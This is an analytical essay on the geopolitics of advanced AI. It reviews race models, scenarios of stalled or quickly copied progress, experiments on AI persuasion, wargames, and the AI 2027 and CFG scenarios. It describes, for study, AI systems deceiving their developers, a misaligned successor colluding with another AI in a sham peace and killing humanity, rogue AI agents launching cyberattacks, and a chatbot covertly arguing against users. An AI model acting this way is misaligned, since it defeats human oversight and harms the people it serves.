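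The risk of losing control of AI would remain as well. Suppose that without the prospect of total defeat, the chance of avoiding war rises from 80% to 95%, and a middle power has a 90% chance of keeping its sovereignty whichever superpower leads. If the chance of keeping control of AI is still 80%, the country's chance of avoiding all three dangers is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 68%, more than double the 32% for an ally in the earlier example. Loss of control accounts for 20 of the 32 percentage points of remaining risk. That risk might also shrink, since an AI too weak to disarm a nuclear power would find it harder to overpower humanity. But it would still be the largest danger in the example, and the one a middle power acting alone could do least to reduce.

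## Outcomes if progress stalls or leads are quickly copied

The race model's three outcomes depend on assumptions about technology that may be wrong. AI may stop improving before it can do its own research or give any state decisive power. Or it may keep improving while rivals copy each advance within months, so nobody stays ahead for long.

### Why a plateau is harder to forecast

Forecasting is easy in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* because a single factor decides everything. If progress levels off before AI can do its own research, that is no longer true, and forecasters again have to estimate economic growth, manufacturing, alliances and the choices of individual leaders.

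Suppose that a state's strength is the product of its AI, its factories and its allies. A state with AI twice as good as its rival's, but 60% of the factories and 70% of the allied support, has 2 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 84% of its rival's strength. If the true figure for factories is 72% rather than the forecast 60%, the two states are about equal. If its AI were 64 times as good, the state would be about 27 times as strong as its rival, and no plausible error about factories would change which state is stronger.

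The three outcomes also become less likely. A state can tolerate coming second if the winner gets no decisive advantage, so it does not have to attack before its rival wins. An AI too weak to escape human control cannot permanently end it. In this case, Amadori and his co-authors worry instead about new weapons, automation and mass manipulation.

### Weapons, jobs and leverage

They warn that weaker AI might still enable weapons that break mutual assured destruction. This seems to conflict with their definition of the case, in which AI is too weak to determine the course of a war between superpowers, since a weapon that disarmed a superpower would surely determine it. The two ideas are compatible if AI contributes indirectly, by making ordinary engineering much cheaper.

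AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A country ahead in AI could then quickly build what it needed to strike a rival's nuclear forces, and the rival would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

An attacker can make up for mediocre weapons by using more of them. In the earlier example, an attacker needed a 99.99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons to be 99% sure of destroying them all. Four independent attempts at each weapon, each with a 90% chance of success, would be enough. But if the attacker does not know where a submarine is, all four attempts will probably miss. Decoys would get cheaper too, and the trailing state has time to catch up on a plateau. The danger is therefore probably greatest soon after one side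 learns to build cheaply.

Fearon doubts that even AGI would end nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he worries instead that AI, even without superintelligence, could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more actors and undermine social cohesion.

Automation could push unemployment to unprecedented levels and leave power extremely concentrated. Employers and governments have to bargain with people whose work they need. If machines do most of the work, income goes mainly to whoever owns the machines, and strikes lose their force. For this to happen after AI progress has stalled, AI would have to be good enough to replace much of the workforce but not good enough to take over AI research. That is possible if most jobs need less original judgement than research does.

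Middle powers face an additional problem because the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* describes how American companies keep their model weights in-house and rent out access, which concentrates both profits and geopolitical leverage at the centre. Suppose a country pays a foreign company $10 billion a year for AI that does work worth $40 billion, and no longer has the staff to do that work itself. Cutting off access would cost the country $30 billion a year and the supplier at most $10 billion. If the country could switch to a rival's AI for $3 billion, the threat of a cutoff would be much weaker. A middle power's leverage therefore depends on whether someone else can copy the best models.

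In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht says a dominant country might demand, for example, land, a military base or a resource. He estimates that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years.

Amadori and his co-authors also consider democracies more exposed than other states, because manipulation could undermine public debate and because concentrated power is contrary to their values. The second reason suggests that concentrated power would do more harm in a democracy, but not that it is more likely to arise there. A democracy's openness makes it easy for foreign governments to manipulate voters, but it also lets those voters hear from journalists and political opponents who can expose false claims.

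### Testing the fear of mass persuasion

Recent experiments leave little doubt that AI can be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

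AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

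In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and those who had talked to AI gave no more in a new donation decision than those who had talked to fundraisers.

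Most people never have a long argument with a chatbot, though. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have a persuasive conversation with it.

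Political campaigns have the same difficulty. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to about 35,000 conversations with voters. If each text went to a different person and each conversation moved opinion by 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be 0.15 points and would fall to about 0.02 points after several months.

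Advertisers also spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated political advertisements in those elections, mostly for Republicans, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from one another. This is weak evidence that AI advertisements and foreign meddling had little effect, since nobody knows how people would have voted without the advertisements, and some covert campaigns may remain undiscovered.

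The experiment with the stealthy chatbot is most relevant to middle powers, whose citizens may all come to rely on assistants from a foreign superpower. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build it, since they can decide which positions their models argue for. An effect of one percentage point in eight weeks is small, but it could decide a close election. A supplier could also continue the persuasion for years and on many subjects, though no one has tested the effect of doing so. For now, mass persuasion looks like a smaller danger than lost economic leverage.

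### Which plateau is still plausible

In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. By December 2026, AI had already moved beyond narrow applications. General-purpose models had out-argued champion debaters, and AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. Even if nobody trained another model, companies and armed forces could keep finding uses for existing ones for years.

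An uneven plateau is more plausible. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman describe "bounded and jagged" intelligence, in which progress stops for at least a while and AI may be outstanding at mathematics or coding but weak at judgement, creativity or some physical work. The evidence from AI laboratories fits this so far, since people still choose the research directions and the clearest speed-ups are on tasks that a computer can grade.

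Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, suggests that persuasion can help show whether AI's progress extends to tasks that are hard to grade, such as AI research. He finds strong persuasive effects in studies but no evidence of AI persuasion outside them. The experiments suggest that AI lacks willing listeners more than it lacks skill. Researchers already read what their AI assistants propose, so the lack of listeners elsewhere is weak evidence about whether AI will learn to do research.

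Progress could also stall after AI has automated AI research, when systems are already extremely capable. The leader's advantage would then shrink as the trailing state approached the same limit.

Governments could easily mistake a pause for a permanent limit. If there were a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough that restarted rapid progress, the chance of one within seven years would be 52%.

### When rivals can copy each advance

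The table summarises Sullivan and Feldman's advice to the United States in each of their eight possible worlds.

| AI's reach | Catching up | China | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project and the strictest export controls |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and let safety work keep pace |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and build resilience |
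| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, or hold back |
| Limited | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and spread AI quickly at home and abroad |
| Limited | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to widen the benefits and share AI selectively |
| Limited | Easy | Racing | Win foreign users with finance, licences and open models |
| Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default, as in the contest over 5G |

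When copying is easy, a breakthrough soon helps everyone, so investors have less reason to pay for the next one. More then depends on getting people, companies and other countries to use AI, which is called diffusion. Sullivan and Feldman want the US government's Development Finance Corporation to help pay for data centres and networks abroad, because China already bundles its technology with loans and building projects. They would also openly release safe versions of important systems if secrecy no longer protected those systems. A country that chose Chinese systems could face surveillance and influence campaigns, though many governments would have the same worry about American systems.

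Being first would still matter somewhat if AI could reach superintelligence. Even a short period in which only China had it would leave the United States vulnerable, so Sullivan and Feldman recommend staying at the frontier while strengthening defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The choice between these strategies depends on how likely copying is to stay easy. Suppose an extra $100 billion of frontier research is worth 10 to a country if copying is hard and 2 if it is easy, while spending the same money on adoption and resilience is worth 5 either way. Research is the better use only if there is more than a 37.5% chance that copying is hard.

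Copying within months would make two of the race model's outcomes less likely. The leader could hardly become dominant before its rivals caught up, and they would have less reason to attack it. But loss of control could become more likely. If ten states or companies each ran a copied superintelligence with an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 40%. Sullivan and Feldman think this shared danger might make an agreement between the United States and China more feasible, though still hard to enforce.

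In late 2026, AI leads are neither clearly easy nor clearly hard to copy. Chinese developers match American models within months, which suggests that copying is easy. But Sullivan and Feldman distinguish the model from the chips, factories and skilled people behind it, which are much harder to reproduce.

China's aims could also change as the technology advances. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would start racing "overnight". The worlds in which China holds back may therefore last only until it sees a reason to race.

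### Preparing to come second

The RAND researcher Brian Jackson argues that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still benefit more from the technology than the winner. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) uses the idea of five AI races and separates the sprint to build advanced AI from the marathon of using it. Jackson expects accidents to be a normal part of that marathon, because AI agents act quickly inside systems that are already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure. He judges success by net benefit, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

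Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that starts late but has costs 5% lower than the winner's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the runner-up starts two years later.

| Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up's total overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 362 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 42 years |
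| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | After 2.8 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

A 5% advantage matters quickly only if the costs of AI nearly cancel its benefits. Jackson chose such cases for his illustration and accepts that resilience matters less when AI's benefits are much larger than its costs. His calculation also depends on the winner not using its two-year lead to attack or coerce anyone. It is most persuasive when rivals can copy each other quickly, because the winner then has little time for attacks or coercion.

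Damage from AI may also cross borders. A country that never joined the sprint could suffer from other countries' accidents without benefiting from the technology, so Jackson regards resilience as insurance for such countries too. They would also have no development debts to repay and could learn from early users' mistakes. He finds that neither the US AI action plan nor China's main AI plans treat managing AI risk as a source of national advantage.

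The "Rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, is mainly about conflict between states. The United States would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it.

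Jackson's plan would help a hospital keep working when its AI system failed, while Frelinger and Mueller's would help the armed forces withstand a rival's new drones. Both would reduce what a country loses by coming second, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller loss makes it easier for states to hold back. Neither plan would offer much protection against a superintelligence that had escaped control. Because the plans don't slow AI development, they also give researchers no extra time to learn how to prevent such an escape.

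## What role-play exercises and written scenarios show

Since researchers cannot yet check their models against a finished race to ASI, some have people play governments and companies in a simulated one. Others describe a possible future in detail. Both methods can include things a payoff table leaves out, such as elections, spies and misunderstandings. But the results depend on what the designer or writer already believed.

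### A race played around a table

In the game Intelligence Rising, four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Each turn represents two years. A team takes up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on others. Teams choose their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using each team's budget, its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and often dice. Radically transformative AI, a category that includes AGI, is at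 the top of the tree. Each team that deploys such a system rolls for its safety, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count how many games ended in cooperation, conflict or catastrophe, and mostly describe frequencies in words.

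| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Teams steal model weights or research secrets | Among the most common actions |
| Several teams reach transformative AI in the last turn | Often |
| The bloc in second place attacks to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
| China invades Taiwan for its chip factories | In about a third of the most recent games |
| States agree to slow down or to develop AI jointly | In a few games, and defections were common |
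| States use nuclear weapons | In a few games |
| A team delays deploying transformative AI over safety fears | Never |

In the role-play games, companies usually sided with their own governments, which left two blocs. The blocs often began to negotiate only when transformative AI was close, and these hurried talks usually failed. If they produced an agreement, one side often broke it, and a cyber or military conflict followed in the last minutes of the game. Games went best when players saw the danger early, built trust and signed agreements with strict verification. Pausing before anyone reached AGI also often prevented a catastrophe. Even then, whether the AI was safe usually depended on a dice roll.

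Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war. They came to think that the state in second place would feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already guaranteed that it would stay independent whoever won. This is the commitment problem again, and they have no solution to it, because technical safeguards against breaking the treaty would require the two states to give each other access to their most sensitive projects.

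### What the rules and the players put in

Some of these patterns follow from the rules. Companies outpaced governments in most games, but the designers built the game so that this happens unless governments act early. The game does not test whether automated research would produce a growing lead, as it does in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, because teams can tie when one of them publishes a breakthrough or the facilitator introduces one. The frequent ties at the finish therefore do not contradict that paper. Ties are also dangerous by design, because each system has its own safety roll and so adds another chance of disaster.

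No team ever delayed deployment, and the rules were not the reason, since facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players already worried about AI safety, which makes the result more striking. But players know when a session is nearly over, which undermines restraint, as a known last round does in RAND's repeated game. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by ending their experimental race at random. Players also suffer no real harm if they gamble with humanity's future and lose.

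The facilitators also found that players on the Chinese team took safety at least as seriously as those on the American team. This is weak evidence about China, because most of the games took place in Britain or the United States and none in mainland China, and many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The Washington think tank CSIS tried a different approach in its *Red Kraken* exercise, where members of Congress played the US government and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Such an agent may imitate past operations well, but it has no precedent to draw on for a rival on the verge of ASI, because China's leaders have never had to decide what to do about one.

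Another weakness is that the evidence relies partly on the facilitators' memory. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they had also designed the game and helped to write the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this. A war in the last ten minutes is easier to remember than an uneventful draw, so "quite a few" attacks may be an overestimate.

### Officials in a simulated crisis

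RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council. Between 10 and 16 players spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser asks what they would recommend to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again.

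*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has already crossed what it considers the AGI threshold and asks the government for support.

Players who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI wanted to hinder China or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage were also more willing to bypass normal government procedures. Everyone had received the same intelligence, so the split came from their judgements about AI and about what mattered most. In the game-theoretic models, whether a state races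 depends on the same judgements. Players also wanted the government to be able to check a company's claim to have built AGI, an ability the models assume it has.

In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is behind it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the scenario in a second report from the *Infinite Potential* series. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to keep it from spreading, and they saw that they could not do both. A week later in the story, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls.

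A government that guessed wrong in the first week might therefore have made an enemy of the country whose help it needed most. This finding is useful even if the attack is unlikely, and it strengthens the case for the planned incident channel between the two countries. The players' request for better ways to trace cyberattacks is less informative, because the scenario withheld information about where the attack came from.

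Only 17 of the 50 participants in these four runs were current or former US officials. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and one run had a single official among its 12 players. Other exercises have had more officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers.

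Girven, who works on the RAND series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year and describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. In the two scenarios above, nobody plays China and China's actions are scripted, so the exercises cannot show how two governments would provoke or reassure each other.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario that runs from 2025 to a decision in late 2027 and then splits into two endings. They wrote it one period at a time, using trends, war games and expert feedback, then scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the catastrophic ending first and added the second to show how the same premises could lead to a better outcome.

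In the story, the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research in mid-2026 and concentrates its computing power in one heavily guarded zone. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American model, which keeps China only a few months behind. The leading American company stays private but works more and more closely with the government. Later that year its researchers find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

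In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to itself, the American and Chinese systems arrange a sham peace, and AI kills humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the AI, brings in outside researchers and takes over the computing power of other American companies. It ends up with an obedient superintelligence and a settlement with China, but a handful of people then hold enormous power.

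The theft is an important assumption because it makes slowing down risky. If China were two years behind, the committee could stop for several months at little risk, and the choice between the endings would be much easier. The story also differs in important ways from the model by Amadori and his co-authors. In the story, the trailing state never launches the major war that they expect from a state about to lose for good, and one committee's vote decides between extinction and survival. In their model, the structure of the race leaves much less room for one vote to decide the outcome.

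### How AI 2027 has held up

Kokotajlo and his co-authors aimed for predictive accuracy, so it is fair to check their dates. They have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened. The table adds later events. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI systems fix faults in real software.

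| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| China begins to merge its AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it by December 2026 |
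| AI speeds up AI progress about 1.7 times | About April 2027 | Probably reached at Anthropic by November 2026 |
| China steals the best American model | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, covering about six months of the scenario in nine months. That figure weights every category equally. Weighting every prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

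An outside assessment in April, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, classed 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable.

In November, METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the doubling in speed at Anthropic. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). This would put real progress five months ahead of the story. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

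If the low end of METR's range is right, AI contributes a factor of only about 1.2, and the story is probably still ahead of reality. The estimate also covers only one company.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved within three months from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now believe had happened by November. Their forecasts had moved away from the story's dates before returning to them, so the story's apparent success is partly due to luck.

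It still did better than most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

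AI 2027's technical predictions have held up much better than its prediction about China's government. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies still release competing models. Known Chinese copying has also relied heavily on distillation, though a successful theft of weights might stay secret. People who trust AI 2027 on the speed of AI have no comparable reason to trust it on how states will respond, which matters more for the race models.

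### Five futures instead of one

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 factors that could change policy decisions and narrowed them to nine that were fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a binding safety agreement exists or whether one developer is at least a year ahead. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and asked outside experts for criticism. It did not try to find the most likely future.

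The CFG futures differ mainly in whether AI-driven research brings rapid progress and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Each future has two endings. In one ending of "Plateau", a slowdown gives people time to adapt and lets cheap AI spread widely. In the other, an American company makes a late breakthrough, a rival matches it within four months and releases the weights, and hackers strip out the safeguards. Progress had looked stuck for about a year before the breakthrough, so this ending is a useful warning for governments that might relax during a pause.

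One discarding rule matters a great deal for the race models because it excludes any arms race without automated AI research. CFG reasoned that AI would not otherwise become a high enough national priority. The rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The scenarios therefore cannot show that an arms race needs automated research, because CFG assumed it. CFG also did not treat decisive strategic advantage as a separate question, since it thought ASI would probably bring one. No scenario from this method is designed to explore Fearon's world, in which ASI arrives and nuclear deterrence survives.

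CFG's exact definitions make the scenarios easier to compare with events. It counts AI research as automated when AI can make the whole process at least three times faster. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is below that. CFG's definition of an arms race requires both governments to have launched large projects aimed at a decisive advantage, for example investments of more than $10 billion. China has spent far more than that on chips and AI, but apparently for other purposes.

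CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive", yet one of its main conclusions is that futures without disruption are unlikely. The method cannot support that conclusion because the team chose which futures to keep. CFG's separate argument that existing AI is already enough to change work and institutions is better evidence.

### Why a good story is not a probability

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. Suppose the chance that a race ends in loss of control is 30%. If a scenario adds that China first nationalises its laboratories, then steals a model and later signs a sham treaty, and each detail has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of the full story is under 4%. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people rate the detailed version as more likely than the plain one. Readers may also make the opposite mistake of dismissing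 the general risk because one detail proves wrong. If China never nationalises its laboratories, AI 2027 will be wrong as written, but the 30% chance of losing control may hardly change.

These games and scenarios are also not independent evidence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on war games, and CFG studied an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and exchanged ideas with the AI 2027 team. They all describe a close race in which safety suffers, but these links explain part of that agreement.

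Games and scenarios are better at showing that something could happen than at showing how likely it is. In Intelligence Rising, players who had spent the whole game on careful safety work sometimes found in the last turn that a rival had stolen their research. One such game is enough to show that an agreement on safety can fail because of poor computer security, and a government can act on that without knowing the odds.

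Even with perfect records, the games would not be forecasts. If 40 groups had the chance to delay deployment and none took it, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of similar groups playing under the same rules would delay. But nobody knows how far a president with months to decide would resemble those players.

Designers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. Kreps thinks that seeing a rival's progress calms governments, while Amadori and his co-authors think it can provoke an attack. Letting only half the groups see each other's research, then comparing how often each half attacked, would give some evidence about who is right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to build and run their own games about AI futures, which would show whether the same patterns appear when somebody else writes the rules.
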